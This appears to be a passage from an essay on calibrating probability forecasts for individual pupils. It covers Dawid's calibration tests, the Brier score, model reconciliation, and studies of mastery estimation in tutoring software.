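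That correspondence can fail without anyone noticing. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) examines a newer kind of model with a parameter for how fast pupils forget. Researchers can recover the parameters exactly if they design the practice for that purpose. But on the standard sets of ordinary classroom records, the best-fitting "forgetting rate" reflected how often pupils answered questions on each topic correctly, and the usual checks did not reveal this. The paper describes this as the generic outcome on such records, whereas Doroudi and Brunskill had shown only that it could happen.

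Sapountzi, Bhulai and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Stopping Rules in Bayesian Adaptive Mastery Assessment*, object to giving every pupil the same initial probability. Their test uses only a pupil's own answers and response times, so it can distinguish a child who remembers that 6 × 4 is 24 from one who works it out by adding. It keeps a measure of certainty for each pupil and stops when further questions are no longer worth the time. They tried it only on simulated students. This is closer to what Mira's teacher wants, but the test still needs a starting distribution and a standard for how fast is fast enough, and somebody has to choose these if they don't come from other pupils.

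## Checking predictions about individuals against what happens

Suppose a tutoring program gives Mira a 90 percent chance of getting her next item right, and she gets it wrong. This hardly counts against the program, because one in ten such predictions should fail. But the program makes thousands of predictions about different pupils, items and days, and researchers can compare them with the pupils' answers. If pupils got only half of their "90 percent" items right, those predictions were too high, even if no two cases were alike.

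Dawid bases an account of individual risk on this comparison. He starts with a probability for each person, wherever it came from, and asks whether the probabilities together fit the outcomes. He doesn't compare them with people's "true" probabilities or assume that these exist. The usual approach, by contrast, is to start with the frequency in a group and ask how it applies to one member.

### Four tests of calibration

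Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Dawid defines four versions, each stricter than the last. To illustrate them, suppose 100 pupils take turns answering two items each, a plain sum and then a word problem. Half the pupils did their homework. Four programs predict every answer.

| Item and pupil | Right answers | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
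|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, homework done | 45 of 50 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Plain sum, no homework | 45 of 50 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Word problem, homework done | 35 of 50 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Word problem, no homework | 15 of 50 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Brier score | | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Overall calibration requires the average forecast to match the overall share of right answers. All four programs pass, because each program's forecasts average 70 percent and pupils got 140 of the 200 items right. This is a weak test, since Program A passes even though it wrongly predicts that word problems are the easier kind.

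Probability calibration makes the same comparison separately for each predicted probability. Program A fails because pupils got only half of its "90 percent" items right. Program B passes because it predicts 70 percent for every item, which matches the overall share that pupils got right.

Subset calibration requires predicted probabilities to match the share of correct answers in any subset that someone picks without looking at the answers or at the information about each case. One such subset is every second answer, and here those are all answers to word problems. Pupils got half of them right, but Program B predicted 70 percent, so it fails. Program C passes if the pupils who did their homework are scattered irregularly through the records.

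Information-based calibration also lets the tester pick the subset using anything the forecaster knew. If the records include homework, the tester can pick the word problems that pupils without homework answered. Those pupils got 30 percent right, but Program C predicted 50 percent, so it fails. Program D passes if the type of item and the homework are the only information available. If the teacher added yesterday's scores to the records, Program D might fail too.

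Dawid defines these tests for infinite sequences, in which chance differences disappear. In a group of 50 answers, the share of right answers can easily differ from a perfectly good forecast by six or seven percentage points by chance.

The Brier score, in the last row of the table, combines the whole record into one number. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

B = average of (f − y)²,

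where f is the forecast and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It uses the same squared penalty as de Finetti's scheme for eliciting probabilities. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that the score splits into two parts. If s is the share of right answers among all the items that received the forecast f, then

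B = average of (f − s)² + average of s(1 − s).

The first part measures miscalibration. The second is small when the forecasts separate the likely from the unlikely, a quality that meteorologists call sharpness. Program A's score of 0.33 is 0.16 for miscalibration plus 0.17 for the second part, and Program C's is 0 plus the same 0.17. Program A therefore separates the items as well as Program C does, but its labels are reversed, and swapping them would remove the miscalibration. Program B's labels are correct, but it doesn't separate the items, so its second part is 0.21.

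### Why a coherent forecaster expects to pass

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a theorem about a forecaster whose probabilities obey the axioms and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A tester decides whether to include each case before its outcome is known, using anything known by then. If the tester includes infinitely many cases, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that, among those cases, the difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happen converges to zero.

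The proof treats the forecaster's errors like winnings in a fair game. Each error is the outcome, 0 or 1, minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, its expected value is zero given everything known so far. This remains true for any selection of forecasts, as long as each is selected before its outcome is known. No error has a variance above 1/4, so the average error shrinks to zero as forecasts accumulate, much as it does under the law of large numbers.

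Von Mises's randomness condition used the same kind of selection rule, but he applied it to a single infinite series with one limiting frequency. Dawid's theorem allows each case to have its own probability and does not require the cases to be independent. A subjectivist can therefore assign probabilities to single cases and still have to check them against observed frequencies.

Dawid describes a forecaster who treats a series of results as independent trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and starts with a flat prior. If Mira's teacher forecasts this way, then after she gets r of n items right, the forecast probability that she gets the next one right is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose Mira gets 90 percent of items right after a right answer and 40 percent after a wrong one. Her long-run share is 80 percent, and the forecasts settle there, so they pass the test that groups forecasts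 by stated probability. But a tester who picks only the items that follow a right answer finds that Mira got 90 percent of them right when the forecasts were about 80 percent, which shows that the teacher was wrong to treat her answers as independent.

The theorem describes only what a coherent forecaster believes will happen. The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, mentions someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but their forecasts will soon be wrong. The theorem does mean that a forecaster cannot dismiss poor calibration as bad luck, because they were certain it would not happen.

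This is a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a teacher forecasts 1,000 answers one after another, giving each a 50 percent chance of being right, and 800 are right. The obvious remedy is to raise her forecasts for similar items, but she knew the earlier results when she made each forecast. If she was coherent, she was committed to treating the answers as tosses of a fair coin, which give no information about the next toss. Dawid concluded that she should revise her probabilities anyway, as an engineer would replace a statistical program that kept failing, and admitted that doing so is incoherent. He wrote that this had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

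Kadane replied that the theorem assumes people can list everything they might ever learn and settle in advance how to respond to it, which no one can do. He added that no finite run of results can contradict a claim about an infinite run. His first point also makes Dawid's advice easier to accept, because a teacher who never worked out all her future responses breaks no commitment when she revises them.

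The theorem depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, found that a coherent person who never learns the outcomes expects to be calibrated only under certain conditions. For example, a teacher who predicts 30 exam results before seeing any of them may have misjudged how hard the exam is, which would make all 30 predictions wrong in the same direction. A coherent teacher allows for this possibility, so she can't be certain of being calibrated.

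### How far calibration fixes a probability

If two forecasters use the same information and both pass the strictest test, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the sequence goes on.

To see why, suppose one of them kept giving forecasts at least five points higher than the other's. A tester could pick out those cases, because both forecasts depend only on information available beforehand. The share of events that happen in those cases would have to match both average forecasts, which is impossible when the averages are at least five points apart. So there can be only finitely many such cases, and the same argument works for any smaller gap.

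The result applies only to forecasters with the same information. Program D used the homework records and Program C didn't, so they give different probabilities for the same word problem. These don't contradict each other, because Program D's forecasts of 70 and 30 percent average out to Program C's 50 percent. Dawid shows that, in general, better-informed forecasts vary around less informed ones. A probability between 0 and 1 can therefore be valid even if fuller information would determine the outcome. In the long run, then, frequencies determine the probability of an individual case relative to a body of information. None of the attempts to work from groups to individuals had achieved this.

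The result constrains the forecast for Mira less than it seems to. Changing the forecast for her next item from 90 to 5 percent, and the forecasts for a million other pupils as well, would not affect any limit in an endless sequence. *The calibration question* (1984) makes a related objection, that calibration judged by limiting frequencies is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. Dawid accepts that calibration fixes no single value, but he argues that a forecaster who has passed many tests has earned some trust in the next case, since other forecasters who pass them would probably give a similar figure. This seems right for weather forecasters, and there is no obvious reason to treat teachers differently.

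The tests also depend on the order of the cases. Dawid doubts that the tests can deal with many students resitting many papers, as in his example of Karl, because different orders could lead to conflicting requirements.

No rule that computes a definite forecast from past results can guarantee calibration. Oakes (1985) showed this by imagining a world designed against the rule, where the real chance of an event depends on the forecast. Whenever the rule gives an event a 30 percent chance, for example, its real chance is 80 percent, and every other forecast is wrong in a similar way.

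Forecasts can change what students do. Cambridge Assessment's *Predicting student performance* mentions that a student who receives a predicted grade may study harder because of it. If many students do this, their results will be better than the forecasts, and if a teacher then raises the forecasts, the students may change their behaviour again.

Randomising partly gets around Oakes's result. Höltgen describes a 1998 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be almost sure of passing the test by stated probability, whatever happens. But Höltgen adds that such methods often end up predicting the average rate, as Program B does. A teacher could get the kind of calibration they guarantee without using anything she knows about individual pupils.

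According to Dawid, the more detailed the information about each person, the harder it is to make valid forecasts from it. He might therefore use only a few characteristics, accepting a forecast that may be less precise so that he can test it properly.

### When two models disagree

Roth and Tolbert reach a similar conclusion without relying on infinite sequences. They concede that one person's probability still depends on which reference class is chosen, as Karl's risk of failing did.

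Predictions are easier to check in groups than one at a time. Suppose two models predict which pupils will pass a test, and their predictions differ by more than ε for at least a share ε of pupils. Those pupils form two groups, one for whom the first model's prediction is higher and one for whom the second model's is higher. At least one of the groups contains ε/2 or more of all the pupils. Within that group, the two models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so whatever share of the group passes, at least one of those averages is off by more than ε/2.

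The data therefore reveal an error and how to correct it. Suppose that, for 1,000 of 10,000 pupils, one model's predictions average 90 percent and the other's average 70 percent, and 720 of the 1,000 pass. The first model's predictions for this group are 18 points too high on average. Subtracting 18 points from each of them lowers the model's Brier score by 0.18², or about 0.032, in the group and by about 0.0032 across all pupils. Anyone can repeat the procedure as long as the models still disagree too often. Each correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least an amount proportional to ε³, and neither score can fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

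In one example, Roth and Tolbert start with models whose Brier scores are at most 0.1 and aim for 95 percent confidence that the corrected models will agree to within five points on 95 percent of cases. This takes about 800 rounds of correction and at most about 34,000 samples. These figures indicate only the rough scale, because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors. Models with worse scores, such as Program D with 0.15, would need more data. Adding a pupil's whole school record wouldn't raise the requirement, because it doesn't grow with the amount of information about each person.

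This is a strong answer to the worry that a school could choose between two equally good models and get very different results for many of its pupils. But it doesn't make the models right. If two models both gave 70 percent to everyone, as Program B does, they would never disagree and the procedure would have nothing to correct. It also doesn't settle Mira's case, because she may be among the 5 percent on whom the corrected models still differ. The samples must also come from the population the school wants to make predictions about.

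### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen's general account of probability fits these results. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a choice of what to record about a situation and a rule for turning that record into a number. A program records Mira's answers and applies its model of learning to them. A gambler records only that a die is symmetrical and divides 1 by the number of faces. So the gambler's number also depends on a model, though an excellent one.

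Such numbers are useful when they are calibrated on a finite set of cases, which Höltgen defines as

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d.

The left side is the sum of the predictions, and the right side is the number of events that happen. If a teacher's probabilities that her 30 pupils will pass add up to 21, then 21 of them should pass.

Suppose someone loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 points by getting wet without one. If the forecasts are calibrated, 30 of every 100 days with a 30 percent forecast of rain are wet. Over those 100 days, the person loses 70 points by always carrying the umbrella and 90 by always leaving it at home. So the person should carry it on all of them, even without knowing which ones will be wet. Höltgen shows that if the forecasts are calibrated at every stated value, the best rule based on the forecast is to carry the umbrella whenever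 the forecast is above 25 percent.

A teacher could use the same method to choose which pupils get an extra lesson, but the forecasts have to be calibrated among pupils who have the same amount at stake. If failing a test does more harm to final-year pupils, she needs forecasts that are calibrated for them separately.

Calibration gives another reason to obey the axioms of probability, one that doesn't depend on betting. If a teacher gives each of 30 pupils a 70 percent chance of passing and a 40 percent chance of failing, she predicts 21 passes and 12 failures, which is 33 results for 30 pupils, so the two percentages cannot both be right.

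Höltgen argues that a calibrated method leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one that separates the cases equally well. This is a reply to Juan Perdomo and Benjamin Recht, whom Höltgen quotes as arguing in 2025 that calibration is useful mainly for communication. The programs in the table support Höltgen's view. A teacher who helps with every item that has less than a 60 percent chance of a right answer would help with word problems if she used Program C, but with plain sums if she used Program A.

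A method's good record is also evidence about its future predictions. If its predictions are on average 20 points too high or too low over a whole population, fewer than 0.4 percent of possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below five points. But the record is a guide to future cases only if they resemble the sample, and no calculation can justify that assumption.

Höltgen's account explains why it is worth giving Mira a probability, but it doesn't make that probability a property of Mira. A method that records different information could also be calibrated on the same pupils and give her a different probability.

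### What later answers say about mastery estimates

Tests of this kind are harder to arrange with real pupils. Zhang and colleagues studied Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor, using records of 543 pupils and 5,039 short lessons. They compared each pupil's estimated probability of mastery at the end of one lesson with the pupil's answers in the next lesson on the same topic. They could include pupils with low estimates because Rori let pupils go on whatever their estimates. If the program had held those pupils back, there would have been no next-lesson answers to compare with their estimates.

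Pupils who finished a lesson with an estimate below 0.3 got 53 percent of the next lesson's questions right at the first attempt, while those with an estimate of 0.98 or above got 83 percent right. But when Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to account for differences between pupils and between problems, the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to about 7. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from who the pupils were and what they were working on. A pupil who is good at mathematics tends to finish one lesson with a high estimate and would tend to do well in the next anyway.

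Which gap matters depends on the teacher's purpose. If she wants to predict how an unfamiliar pupil will do in the next lesson, she can use all 30 points, because she doesn't need to know why the estimate is informative. If she is deciding whether to keep Mira on the present lesson until her estimate rises, the 7 points are more relevant, though they may still overstate the benefit. Zhang and colleagues warn that their correlations don't prove higher mastery caused the better results.

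Pupils with similar estimates also scored very differently. The standard deviation of their next-lesson scores was 28 points after the lowest estimates and 22 after the highest. If every pupil in the top group had an 83 percent chance on each of ten questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 12 points. The remaining variation must come from differences between pupils or lessons that the estimate did not account for.

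The study doesn't test whether the estimates are calibrated. If they were, about 98 percent of pupils with an estimate of 0.98 would have mastered the lesson they had just finished. Their performance in the next lesson can't show whether that many had.

### Predicting how long mastery will take

In *Forecasting Future Student Mastery*, Slater and Baker (2019) tried to predict when a student would reach mastery, which is the third thing a teacher may want to know about Mira. They used two existing models of learning, Bayesian knowledge tracing and performance factors analysis. Performance factors analysis computes the log odds of a right answer by adding together a number for how easy the skill is, a weight for each right answer so far, and a different weight for each wrong one.

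Tony Bates, a consultant and author on online learning, has critically reviewed Slater and Baker's attempt to predict when students would master a skill. They analysed nearly 200,000 records, each of one student working on one skill, from 22,000 students who used ASSISTments, a free mathematics program that let them advance after three right answers in a row. Knowledge tracing was poor at predicting when a student would reach mastery. Performance factors analysis predicted this to within two or three practice opportunities. Neither method fully captured students who improved suddenly.

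One reason knowledge tracing predicts poorly may be that it assumes a pupil who doesn't know a skill has the same chance of learning it at every item. If that chance is 10 percent, she needs ten items on average to learn it, but about one pupil in eight still hasn't learned it after twenty. Those pupils can expect to need another ten, just as they did at the start. Even if the model were true, it could predict the average number of items pupils need much better than the number any one pupil needs.

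The bigger problem is that, before the analysis, Slater and Baker removed every record in which the student never reached mastery, about 30,000 by Bates's count. Dawid's theorem requires the tester to decide whether to include a case before learning its outcome. Dawid notes that otherwise the tester could manipulate the result at will, for example by keeping only the days on which it didn't rain. The error of two or three opportunities therefore describes only students who reached mastery, and a teacher who has just started Mira on a skill doesn't know whether she will be one of them.

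Students who never reached mastery were removed because they have no date to compare with the forecast. But a forecast can instead give a probability, such as a 60 percent chance that Mira will reach mastery within the next five items. For students who get that far in the lesson, the outcome is yes or no, so the Brier score works for all of them, including those who never reach mastery.

### Bates's objections

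Bates has four objections to the research itself. He argues that pieces of knowledge are connected, so researchers should not model and test them separately. Learning develops gradually, so it makes no sense to treat a skill as either known or unknown. He also thinks that getting a test item right is a poor measure of mastery, which people show by applying what they know in new situations. Even a successful forecast would be of little use, in his view, because it wouldn't explain why a pupil is stuck or how to teach the pupil differently. He worries that such research will lead people to deny that learning has happened unless a statistical method detects it.

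The second objection is valid for knowledge tracing, and Pelánek's simulations showed how much the two-state assumption can distort an estimate. It doesn't apply to performance factors analysis, the model that forecast better, because that model allows the chance of a correct answer to rise gradually. The objection to single test items is partly mistaken, because the program required three correct answers in a row, though that is still a weak standard.

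The objection about isolated skills is sound, but it is more a reason to improve the models than to rule out prediction. Rori's results support this, because an estimate for one lesson carried some information about the next, even after accounting for differences between students.

Bates's doubt about usefulness is the most serious. If a forecast puts a pupil far from mastery, a teacher could stop setting more of the same items and try another explanation. But Slater and Baker's method removed the records of such pupils, so their results can't show whether the forecasts would have identified them. A forecast from past practice also assumes that the practice will continue unchanged. Once the teacher changes her approach, she has no frequency to consult unless other teachers have made the same change.

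Newer work includes the weeks in which pupils did nothing. Qiu, Thomas and colleagues, in *From Heuristics to Analytics*, used records of 425 middle-school students to predict how many new skills each would master in the following week. Their best model missed by 3.5 skills on average, compared with 5.2 for simple rules such as repeating last week's number. They also interviewed eight college students who worked as tutors. The tutors trusted explanations that drew on several weeks of a pupil's history, but were sceptical of claims about ability unless the term was clearly defined. One tutor didn't think children should see the words "low learning rate".

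### Scoring answers instead of mastery

In Qiu and colleagues' study, a student counted as having mastered a skill when a statistical model estimated the student's proficiency at above 0.95. The same model supplied some of the information for the forecasts. The forecasts therefore predicted what the model would calculate the following week, and a forecaster could do well by learning how the model behaves, whether or not the students had learned the skills.

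Every check in this section needs an outcome that someone can record as 1 or 0. Mira's next answer and her result on next week's test can be recorded this way, but a latent "known" state cannot. The Brier score depends only on the forecast of the answer, and Beck and Chang showed with three sets of parameters that very different probabilities of knowing a skill can lead to the same forecast for a pupil's first answer.

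Under the pool definition, a long test gives a teacher a better estimate of mastery, but it still samples only part of the pool. A pupil whose true proportion is exactly 0.8 is a master, but gets at least 80 of 100 random items right only about 56 percent of the time. A pupil at 0.75 is not a master, but does so about 15 percent of the time. A forecaster who knew both true proportions would give the first pupil a 100 percent probability of mastery and a 56 percent probability of passing the test. If the teacher scored the probabilities of mastery against the test results, the forecaster would look badly calibrated despite knowing the true proportions.

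Learning software usually stops setting items on a skill once it classifies a pupil as having mastered it, so later answers test its most confident estimates least. A school could check these estimates by giving every pupil who has moved on a few items on the same skill some weeks later. The program would have to record beforehand how likely each pupil was to answer correctly, so that those probabilities could be scored against the answers.
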